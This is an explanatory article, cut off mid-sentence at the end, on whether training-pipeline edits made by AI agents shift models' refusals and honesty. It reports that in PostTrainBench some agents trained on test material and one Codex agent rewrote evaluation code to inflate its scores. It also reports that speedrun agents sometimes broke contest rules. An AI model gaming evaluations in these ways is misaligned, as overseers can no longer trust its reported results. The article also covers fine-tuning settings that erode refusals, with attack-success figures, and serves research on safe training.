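# Do efficiency changes found by AI agents alter how trained models behave?

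## What agents change in a training pipeline

A language model is a program that predicts text, and its behavior, including which requests it refuses, comes from its training. Training is expensive, so developers keep looking for efficiency changes, which are edits to the training pipeline that reach the same score with less time, computing power or data. People used to find all of these edits by hand, but since about late 2025 AI agents have found some too. An agent here is a language model that writes and runs code on its own, often for days. It can try thousands of edits and keep those that improve a chosen metric.

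The metric an agent tries to improve usually measures how well or how fast the model learns to predict text. People who use the finished model also care whether it helps with crimes when asked and whether it admits when it doesn't know something. An edit that improves the metric might leave these behaviors unchanged, or it might change them without anyone noticing because people are watching the metric.

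### From raw text to an assistant

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes its predictions using its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set the weights in stages.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developers feed the model a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. After pretraining, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. It may answer a question, or it may produce more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions.

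Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate the assistant's side of example conversations written by people or other models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labeled. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage to keep the model from drifting too far. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a reward, and the update makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from checking whether a sum is correct or from predicting which answer people would prefer. Developers teach most refusals during post-training.

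Pipelines differ in which of these stages they include. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a small but complete published pipeline, runs pretraining, SFT and RL in that order and leaves out DPO. Training a model about as capable as GPT-2 with it costs about $48, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent to train GPT-2 in 2019.

### The settings

The loss is the average error in predicting text. For a passage of N tokens,

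L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens),

so the loss is low when the model keeps giving high probability to the token that comes next. Validation loss is the same average on text that the developers held back from training.

The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves every weight a small step against its gradient: w ← w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η sets the step size. AdamW, for years the standard choice, also divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients and pulls all weights slightly towards zero (weight decay). Muon, a newer optimizer, updates a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the update so that a few strong directions do not dominate it.

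The learning rate, η in the formula, sets the size of the step, and a schedule normally lowers it towards the end of training. Batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each update. Initialization is the choice of random starting values for the weights, including how large they are. Context length is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, usually the initial weights and the order of the data.

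Training runs with identical settings can produce models that perform differently. Karpathy gives an example in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which records the fastest ways to train a model to GPT-2's level. He ran the same training command seven times and scored each model on CORE, a set of 22 capability tests. The scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven models fell below the pass mark of 0.2565.

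### Disposition and capability

CORE measures capability, meaning what a model can do when a prompt calls for its best effort. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Two models with the same capability can have opposite dispositions. For example, both may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent, but one does so for anybody who asks and the other declines. Similarly, a test that counts correct answers gives the same score to two models that each get 70 of 100 trivia questions right, even if one invents answers to the remaining 30 and the other says it doesn't have the answer.

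Capabilities are also much easier to measure than dispositions. A capability test has an answer key, so a program can mark it in minutes and run it repeatedly. Measuring a disposition requires counting how often a behavior occurs across many varied prompts, and someone has to decide what counts as a refusal or a lie.

### The agent's loop

An agent that works unattended needs a cheap automatic score. Karpathy built the best-known example around one in March 2026. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives an agent a small model, a single graphics processor and three files. The first file prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not touch it. The second holds a person's instructions in plain English. The third contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and there "everything is fair game". The agent then goes round a cycle, which the codebase guide *Autoresearch*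 lays out in roughly these steps:

1. Read the instructions and form a guess, for instance that a deeper network would do better.
2. Edit the training file and save the edit in version control.
3. Train a fresh model for five minutes.
4. Read the validation loss from the output.
5. If the loss fell, keep the edit and build on it. If it did not, restore the old file.

The agent can run about a hundred such cycles overnight. Karpathy measures the loss in bits per byte of text, which does not depend on how the model splits text into tokens, so scores stay comparable when the agent changes the architecture. He acknowledges a drawback of the five-minute limit. The loop finds the best model for one machine in that time, and the same edits may not suit a longer run or a larger network.

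Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that an agent ran about 700 experiments over two days and found 20 edits that helped. Together they sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. According to Karpathy's own leaderboard entry, a private version of autoresearch did the search on a 12-layer model, the edits carried over to 24 layers, and the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

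Most of that saving came from training on less text. Karpathy reused the previous record's launch command and changed only the ratio of training tokens to weights, which he cut by about 8%, from 9.5 to 8.7. With the agent's edits, the model learned enough from less text to pass.

Karpathy listed several of the edits in a post, and the blog gu-log retells it. By the account in gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, three of them concerned attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one:

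- A normalization step lacked a multiplier, which left attention spread too thinly over the text.
- The value embeddings, extra vectors that feed into attention, had no regularization at all, meaning nothing held their size in check.
- Some layers looked back over only a limited band of tokens, and Karpathy had forgotten to tune its width.

The others were standard training settings. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) lists AdamW's two averaging constants (its "betas"), the weight decay schedule, and the network's initialization. A careful engineer might have caught any of these in a code review. But each one changes what the network computes, its starting weights, or how training updates them, so the finished model has different weights from the one the old recipe would have produced.

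Before accepting the edits, Karpathy trained the larger model five times. The average CORE score was 0.2690, well above the pass mark, and the validation loss was 0.71808, compared with 0.71854 for the previous record. The project's written rules for new records also cover whether a change bloats the code and whether it works for models of other depths, but they include no test of refusal or honesty.

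### Speedruns

Nanochat borrows many of its ideas from an older public contest, the nanoGPT speedrun. Entrants use eight processors to train a model of 124 million weights to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as they can. (A loss of 3.28 is about the uncertainty of a choice among 27 equally likely tokens.) METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

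Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human, and they involve different kinds of edits. Locus merged steps in the loss calculation, and Aster improved how the code reads and writes memory. These edits are meant to do the same arithmetic faster, and apart from rounding they should leave the trained model unchanged. Hiverge worked partly on distributing the computation across processors and partly on the gating of skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers. Station raised the minimum learning rate and added a curriculum of short sequences, which changes how the model learns and what it learns from. In deciding whether to accept an edit, its effect on learning matters more than the size of the speed-up.

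Station also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring the attention window setting, a bug that humans had missed for months. A pipeline therefore doesn't always do what its settings file specifies.

METR rated the four contributions shallow to moderate in originality and added that four cases are too few to distinguish agents from recent human entrants. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed or how closely people steered the agents. Ideas from the speedrun can still reach frontier-scale models. Muon began as a human entry and was later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

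A newer track of the contest measures entries by training steps (updates of the weights) instead of time. The data and architecture are fixed, and entrants may change only the optimizer, the initialization and related settings such as the learning rate, its schedule and weight decay. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the coding agents Codex (OpenAI, running GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (Anthropic, running Opus 4.7) worked on this track for two weeks, making about 10,000 runs and using about 14,000 processor-hours. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990, and Codex reached 2,950.

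The record rests on a stack of settings, of which these are the main ones:

| Setting | What it controls | Value in the 2,930-step stack |
|---|---|---|
| Main optimizer | How gradients become updates for the large weight matrices | Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon, in its normal phase to step 2,500 |
| Second optimizer | The same, for the feed-forward and attention-value matrices | SOAP |
| Muon learning rate | Step size | 0.0375 |
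| Muon weight decay | Pull of the weights towards zero | 0.025 |
| Learning-rate schedule | How the step size falls during the run | Power 1.2, planned for 3,050 steps |
| AdamW betas | How long averages of past gradients last | 0.8 and 0.99 |
| Update-to-weight floor | Smallest update relative to the size of the weights | 0.3825 |

The model reaches the target loss before its learning rate schedule ends, while the learning rate is still falling. This suits a contest that stops counting when the model reaches the target, but it would be less suitable for a model intended for actual use.

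Earlier stacks changed the initialization. Claude Code's best first-round stack, at 3,100 steps, set the initialization scale of the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) to 0.7, and its second-round stack, at 3,040 steps, also included an embedding initialization. Prime Intellect lists no initialization scale for the record stack. Settings were added and dropped between rounds. The agents tended to add components, seldom tried removing one, and had a poor grasp of how the components interacted.

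The agents were also weak at inventing new methods. In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Contra-Muon came from a human contributor's public code. The agents were also not fully autonomous. People stepped in about 100 times over the project, mostly to see what an agent was doing and sometimes because it had broken the contest's rules. Still, the agents did most of the tuning, and the result beat the human record.

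The agents were scored only on the number of steps to the target loss, with a statistical threshold to keep a lucky seed from winning. Prime Intellect reports no test of the trained models' behaviour. A refusal test would have made little sense, because the contest ends when pretraining reaches the target and the models are never trained as assistants. If an optimizer setting affects refusal, the effect would appear after a post-training stage that the agents never ran, and it might not show up in the loss, which averages over all kinds of text.

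### Agents in post-training

Other researchers have used agents in the later stages of training, where developers shape refusals. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small pretrained model, one benchmark to improve on, a single processor and ten hours. The agent received no starter code or training data, but it could search the web, collect or write examples, and choose any training method. The study used four models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science questions, programming, function calling (writing correct commands for other software), creative writing and health advice. None of the benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

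Although the agents had a lot of freedom, they all relied on SFT and spent their effort on data and settings. DPO appeared once, and only agents running Claude models tried RL. They always used it as a second stage after SFT, with a plain correctness check as the reward.

In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across the benchmarks. The unmodified pretrained models averaged 7.5%, and their developers' own assistant versions averaged 51.1%. These figures are already old. Scores rose quickly even within the study, where Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 9.9%.

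On narrow targets, agents sometimes outperform the official post-trained versions of a model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own assistant version. Rank and colleagues caution against reading too much into this, because official post-training has many goals, including safety, while the agent only had to raise one benchmark score. This caution matters even more when choosing between the two models, because the agent's score doesn't measure whether its version still refuses any requests.

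Agents told to raise a score may do so in ways nobody wanted. Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the runs and found 23 cases in which agents had trained on test material or something close to it. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, accounted for 12 of the 23 cases, in 84 runs. In an earlier version of the experiment, a Codex agent rewrote part of the evaluation code to inflate its results.

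### Inside large laboratories

In a post that Kahn quotes, Karpathy predicts that "all LLM frontier labs" will use this method. He plans to have a swarm of agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones, with humans "(optionally)" contributing at the edges. He concedes that a frontier lab's training code is far more complicated than the 630 lines his agent worked on.

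The closest outside look at such a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data. The data included metrics on pretraining and RL, according to METR's description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

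METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

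That is strong evidence that AI now does much of the work of improving models at one leading laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about pipelines in particular, because AI can speed up research in many ways besides editing an optimizer, most obviously by writing code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but cautions that this does not mean they did eight times as much research.

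METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, provides more direct evidence. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, primarily because it performed strongly on a budget version of the nanoGPT speedrun. The newest models are therefore good at this kind of search. It is much harder for outsiders to learn which of their edits have gone into Anthropic's own training runs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

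## Why the same loss can hide different behaviour

When an agent keeps an edit because it lowered the loss, or because it shortened the run at the same loss, it treats the new model as a fair replacement for the old one. This is unsafe because many different settings of the weights can reach the same loss, and they may produce different behaviour on inputs unlike those used to compute it.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on data held back from training. The optimizer, starting weights and seed determine which of these models it produces, and developers often choose them for convenience.

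### An example with two weights

A simple model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two input numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its training data contain one example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. If the loss is half the squared error, it is zero whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that equation.

Suppose both weights start at zero and training uses gradient descent. The gradient is the error times the input, which at the start is −5 × (1, 2) = (−5, −10). The input never changes, so every step changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁. The weights therefore move along the line (c, 2c), where the prediction is 5c, and stop at (1, 2).

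Sign descent is a simplified form of Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies. It uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Both weights now rise along the line (c, c), where the prediction is 3c. If the steps shrink towards the end, the weights settle at (5/3, 5/3).

| Training | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction for (2, 4) | Prediction for (1, −1) |
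|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5 | 10 | −1 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from (4, −2) | (5, 0) | 5 | 10 | 5 |

All three models have zero loss. They also agree on (2, 4), which has the same proportions as the training example, so they would score the same on a validation set made of such inputs. They disagree on (1, −1), and the training data doesn't determine which one is right.

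Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to end at one kind of solution when many fit the data equally well. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) analysed it for linear models like this one in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*. Gradient descent from zero ends at the solution with the smallest Euclidean length, which here is √5 (about 2.24), compared with 2.36 for the sign solution. They also proved that Adam itself ends with weights of equal size whenever such weights can fit the data, as they can here.

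Wilson and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which one input feature gives the right answer and all the others are useless for new cases. Gradient descent classified new cases perfectly. Adam and two related optimizers fitted the training data just as well, but gave the useless features as much weight as the good one and put every new case in the same class. A held-out test would catch that failure. Underspecification is harder to deal with because the models' held-out scores are equal too.

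### Language models with equal loss

Comparing language models at exactly equal loss is hard because nobody knows the lowest loss that real text allows. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by generating artificial text from random grammars and other known rules. They could then calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until their loss was close to it.

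Liu and colleagues trained one model normally with AdamW, to a loss of 3.204, and another with an extra objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks, to a loss of 3.206. They then tested how well a simple classifier could identify the hidden grammar of a sentence from each model's internal representations. The classifier scored 89.9% with the first model and 83.1% with the second. With a lookup table of the exact probabilities, which had the best possible loss of 3.196, it scored only 71.2%. They also found that the classifier's accuracy kept rising when they continued training a model after its loss had levelled off.

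This showed early on that equal pretraining loss doesn't guarantee equal usefulness. But the text was artificial, the models filled in blanks instead of continuing text, and the sabotage was deliberate, so we can't infer much from it about how often an ordinary edit has such an effect.

Liu and colleagues attributed their results to flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the noise in SGD pushes a fully trained model towards flatter regions, and their flatter models did better on later tasks. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) casts doubt on this explanation, at least for fine-tuned models. Among models with matching validation loss, a measure of flatness did not reliably predict which gave better answers. Lower validation loss, however, usually meant better answers, with correlations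 between loss and judged quality ranging from −0.38 to −0.88.

There is now a demonstration on realistic text as well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, start from the fact that pretraining text comes from several sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and that each source has its own ideal weights. Two models can have the same average loss even though these ideals lie close together around one and far apart around the other. In a simplified setting, where the loss for every source is a bowl of the same shape, they prove that

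expected loss on a new task = C + (a/K) · σ²,

where C is the expected training loss, a is the curvature of the bowls, K is the number of sources and σ² measures how widely the ideals are scattered. Less scatter means a lower loss on new tasks even if C stays the same.

The Nexus optimizer is designed to reduce the scatter. It takes several small steps, each on a randomly chosen source, and passes the combined movement to a standard optimizer such as AdamW in place of the gradient. A model with 3 billion weights trained this way had nearly the same pretraining loss as the baseline, but its accuracy was 15% better on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 8% better on the harder MATH500 and 4% better on the programming test HumanEval. The difference was an improvement in this case, but the pretraining loss alone would not have revealed it.

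### Optimizers and the kind of solution

A neural network's loss has many valleys, and different optimizers can take different paths and end in different valleys. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes it misleading to think of training as descent into a single bowl, as engineers often do, where a better optimizer only reaches the bottom sooner. Models trained with different optimizers may differ in how much they forget or how many weights they really use. Pascanu and colleagues want researchers to design optimizers with such properties in mind, even if those optimizers are somewhat slower.

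Pascanu and colleagues' evidence is small in scale, and they describe their examples as closer to thought experiments. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits, one after another, starting from the same weights each time. With Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights affect one another, the network forgot less of the earlier versions than with SGD or AdamW, and its internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. They concede that rewriting the model's architecture might achieve whatever a new optimizer can, which gives someone reviewing an agent's edits a reason to check changes to both the optimizer and the architecture.

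Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, measured how much models disagree. They trained four kinds of network with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast how much the prices of large American stocks would swing the next day. Most of the twelve combinations had statistically indistinguishable errors. To separate the optimizer's effect from chance, they then gave the optimizers the same starting weights and data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, predictions from models trained with different optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as predictions from repeated runs with the same optimizer. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, even though the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%.

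These differences affected decisions. In a simulated portfolio, two of the networks earned nearly the same return for the risk taken, but one replaced 16.3% of its holdings per day and the other 10.5%.

The one exception among the twelve was the transformer trained with Adam and with Muon, where changing the optimizer made no more difference than repeating the training run. This comparison is the closest to current language models, which are mostly transformers. Stock prices are also so noisy that many different forecasts can be equally good, and a simple linear method had the lowest error in the study. Text may leave less room for such variation. The 1.3 to 7.8 range therefore probably does not carry over to language models.

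### The evidence that data matters more

The best case for relaxing about efficiency changes comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They collected over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) and plotted each one's loss on general text against its loss on tests of knowledge and common sense. The checkpoints from one pipeline fall on a curve of the form

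test loss ≈ K · (validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of data, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the pipeline at a time. If the new checkpoints fall on the old curve, the change affects only how far along the curve the model gets, and equal validation loss still implies about equal test loss.

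Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a long way. Changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it only slightly, even when the change was from a transformer to Mamba, which works on quite different principles. Model size, context length, learning rate, schedule and weight decay made almost no difference. The paper concludes that developers should choose data carefully, while architectures and other settings "can be freely optimized for training efficiency".

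The optimizer part of that conclusion rests on a narrow test. The researchers excluded runs with plain Adam because they generally failed to converge, and did not try Muon. That left AdamW with two schedules, two learning rates and two values of weight decay. The researchers acknowledge that an unusual optimization method might still move the curve, and Nexus appears to do so. They also leave open whether models on the same curve behave alike.

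In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with six optimizers, including Adam and Muon, from the same starting weights and on the same data. They then compared the models' losses on more than 20,000 batches of validation text. The difference in loss between any two optimizers was nearly the same on every batch. If one beat another by 0.05 on some batch, it beat it by about 0.05 on the rest. After 2,000 steps, the agreement between Adam and each of the other five exceeded 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The pattern also held under moderate changes of architecture, but training on text from a different source could break it.

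This is good evidence that a new optimizer doesn't make a model better at predicting one kind of text and worse at another during pretraining. It is weaker evidence about behavior, because the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Two models may both give that token 40% and divide the other 60% very differently, and a model writing its own answer will sometimes choose a token from that 60%. Zhang and colleagues also found that the optimizers produced quite different weights and internal representations, even though the pattern of losses matched.

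Differences that pretraining loss doesn't show can appear later, when developers fine-tune the model. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pretrained nearly 600 models and fine-tuned them about 29,000 times on mathematics, general instructions and music. Models trained with the Muon optimizer consistently reached a lower pretraining loss than those trained with AdamW. But once the models had seen enough pretraining text, the AdamW models learned the new task better and forgot less. On one mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per weight for models with 30 million weights, and at 10 for models with 600 million.

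The two-weight models show that models with equal loss can forget different amounts. When both are trained further on the input (1, 0) with the target 2, they end with w₁ = 2 and w₂ unchanged, because only w₁ affects that prediction. The gradient descent model now has weights (2, 2) and predicts 6 for the original example, an error of 1. The sign descent model has weights (2, 5/3) and predicts 5.33, an error of a third.

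Weight decay, one of the settings that Karpathy's agent tuned, can have a similar effect. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a model of about a billion weights reached a pretraining loss of 2.6088 with weight decay set to 0.1 and 2.7064 with it set to 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the model with the higher pretraining loss did noticeably better. An agent that kept only changes that lowered pretraining loss would have discarded the higher setting.

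The two sides are therefore compatible, because with the data fixed, ordinary settings seem to have little effect on how a pretrained model's loss translates into test performance, but they can affect how later training changes the model. Developers teach most refusals in that later training, and models that match after SFT can still diverge in a later stage. None of these studies measured refusal or honesty, so they give a reason to test whether either shifts but don't show that it does.

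### Whether a benchmark average could show a shift

D'Amour and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether models with equal scores differ in disposition. They produced 100 versions of BERT, an older language model, that differed only in their random seeds. The versions had similar accuracy but varied widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. A difference between one old model and one new model may therefore be due to the seed rather than the edit.

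Averages hide such shifts partly because the relevant cases are rare. Suppose one in every 100,000 tokens of the validation text is a word that a refusal depends on, and an edit makes the model about 150 times less likely to produce it. The loss on that token rises by about 5, but the average rises by only 0.00005, which is too small to notice next to the speedrun's target of 3.28.

Adding a refusal test to a large benchmark would not help much if people still looked only at the average score. If refusal were a 23rd test in CORE, a fall of ten percentage points in the refusal rate would lower the score by about 0.004, while Karpathy's seven runs of the same command differed by as much as 0.017.

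Changes can also cancel out. Two models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly can differ on up to 60 of them if they fail on entirely different questions. Even when nothing cancels out, an average doesn't show where the models differ. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared a Mamba model and a Llama model trained on the same text. Their average test losses were 3.88 and 4.04. The losses were almost identical on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (3.01 and 3.02), but much further apart on the easier set of ARC science questions (5.27 and 5.73).

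Whether a test reveals a change in behaviour also depends on how it is scored. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer, so the models never wrote anything and could not refuse or invent a fact. If a test does have the model write its answers, a refusal normally counts as a mistake, so a model that starts declining harmless questions will lose points, and the average may show it. The score will not change if the model starts helping with harmful requests, because an ordinary capability test contains none.

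## Judging a change of optimizer, learning rate or batch size

An agent can change the optimizer, learning rate or batch size in a line or two of code. Each affects how quickly the loss falls, but also how far and in which directions training moves the weights. This matters most in fine-tuning, when a model that already refuses harmful requests may stop refusing some of them as it learns something new.

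Researchers have directly counted the refusals lost when the learning rate or batch size changes. Three 2026 papers compared the optimizers AdamW and Muon, but they measured accuracy, forgetting and resistance to typos, so their results are only indirect evidence of how changing the optimizer might affect refusals.

### How each optimizer moves the weights

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the gradient G is a matrix of the same shape. For a whole matrix, the SGD rule is

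W ← W − ηG.

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (M) and one of its square (S):

M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)G
S ← β₂S + (1 − β₂)G²
W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηM̂ / (√Ŝ + ε).

The squaring, division and square root apply to each weight separately. β₁ and β₂ are the betas, λ is the weight decay, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero.

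Muon keeps only the average M and factors it as M = UΣVᵀ. Here U and V hold a set of directions, and Σ holds the strength of the gradient along each of them. Muon throws the strengths away and keeps the directions:

W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

In practice it uses a fast approximation to this factoring, and developers usually train the embeddings and other weights outside the layer matrices with AdamW.

For example, suppose the gradient has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying it by the input (1, 1) gives (3, 3), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the gradient acts three times as strongly on the first input as on the second.

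| Optimizer | Rows of the first step | Strength for input (1, 1) | Strength for input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| AdamW, without weight decay | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

SGD learns the strong pattern three times as fast as the weak one. On the first step, AdamW moves every weight by the same amount, and in this case it doesn't learn the weak pattern at all. Its running averages of the gradients make this effect less extreme on later steps. Muon learns both patterns equally fast.

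An optimizer's way of updating weights affects the finished model, an example of implicit bias. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) proved that on a simple linear problem, a simplified Adam finds the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, while a simplified Muon finds the one that stretches its inputs as little as possible. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained small GPT-2 models with AdamW and Muon and measured the stable rank of their matrices, which is roughly the number of directions a matrix substantially uses. The average was 66 with AdamW and 115 with Muon.

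The batch size affects each update through G, which is an average over the batch. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient and fewer updates per pass through the data. Gradient accumulation has the same effect with less memory, because the program adds up the gradients from several small batches before each update.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Refusal erosion is a drop in a model's refusal rate caused by a later training stage. It can happen even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argued in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that much of this erosion comes from badly chosen training settings, although many researchers had treated it as unavoidable.

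They worked mainly with two small chat models from Meta, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B, and fine-tuned them on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 everyday instructions with answers. They started from an earlier study's settings (AdamW, a learning rate of 0.00002 and 16 examples per update), then varied the learning rate, batch size, number of accumulation steps and number of epochs (passes through the data). For the larger model, the learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and the batch size from 16 to 256.

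A fair test must rule out that a gentler setting looks safer just because the model has learned less. One pass through Dolly takes 900 updates with a batch of 16 and about 56 with a batch of 256. Kim and colleagues therefore gave the slower runs more passes. They also scored every model on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-4o grades the answers from 1 to 10.

Each model then received 520 harmful requests, and the attack success rate is the share that drew an unsafe answer. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate fell from 15.96% (83 answers) with the original settings to 4.62% (24 answers) with the best settings, while the MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all helped. Another method, averaging the weights over the course of training, reduced the rate to 2.70%.

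The same pattern appeared with Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions, and with small models from two other developers:

| Model and training data | Original settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% | 2.70% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% | 3.08% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.46% | 13.27% | 3.08% |
| Phi-3-3B, Dolly | 49.04% | 18.27% | 1.54% |

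Kim and colleagues' result bears on efficiency, although they were not studying it. With the safer settings, models learn more slowly and need more epochs to become equally useful, so training takes more compute. An agent told to shorten a fine-tuning run would tend to raise the learning rate and cut the epochs, and the conversation score might not reveal any resulting loss of safety.

A reviewer can't assume that a shorter run does less damage, because the effect of training for more epochs depended on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00005, attack success stayed high however long training continued, but at 0.00002 it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with further training.

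### How far to trust the 5%

The main figures come from keyword matching. A program counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, which includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal", but also "Hello!" and "As an". An answer that calls a request illegal and then explains how to do it would count as safe, while a harmless but muddled answer with none of these phrases could count as a successful attack.

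Kim and colleagues partly guarded against this by having GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of the Dolly models' answers from 1 to 5. The average was 1.59 with the original settings, 1.34 with the best settings and 1.02 with weight averaging. This is the same order as with the keyword list, so the improvement isn't just a product of that list, though the exact percentages may be.

Kim and colleagues may also have chosen their settings using the same 520 harmful requests they report on, since they describe no separate set for picking the best model. If so, 4.62% probably makes the method look better than it is, because the best result of many runs is usually partly luck. They don't report how the rate varies across seeds, so we don't know how much it would change if they repeated the training.

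Other tests showed smaller gains. With the Llama model trained on Dolly, the best settings reduced attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise harmful requests, from 57.5% to 48.9%. On a test designed to provoke toxic text, the rate rose slightly, from 5.7% to 6.4%. The score on complicated but harmless prompts fell from 80.5 to 74.8, which might reflect over-refusal, although the score doesn't separate refusals from other poor answers. Weight averaging did better than the best settings on both WildJailbreak (37.3%) and the harmless prompts (80.0).

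TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, is the closest the paper comes to measuring honesty. The Llama model scored 32.6 with the original settings, 37.2 with the best settings and 49.4 with weight averaging. The comparison leaves out the chat model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the better settings preserved its truthfulness or only lost less of it. The test also doesn't measure whether a model admits that it doesn't know something.

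The training data made at least as much difference as the settings. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on ORCA, another harmless instruction set, attack success was zero with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. A learning rate that is safe for one dataset may therefore be unsafe for another, so a reviewer should ask for a refusal test of a model trained on the data the pipeline will use.

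### Averaging the weights

The averaging method keeps a second copy of the weights, A, which starts as the original model. After each update of the working weights W, it applies

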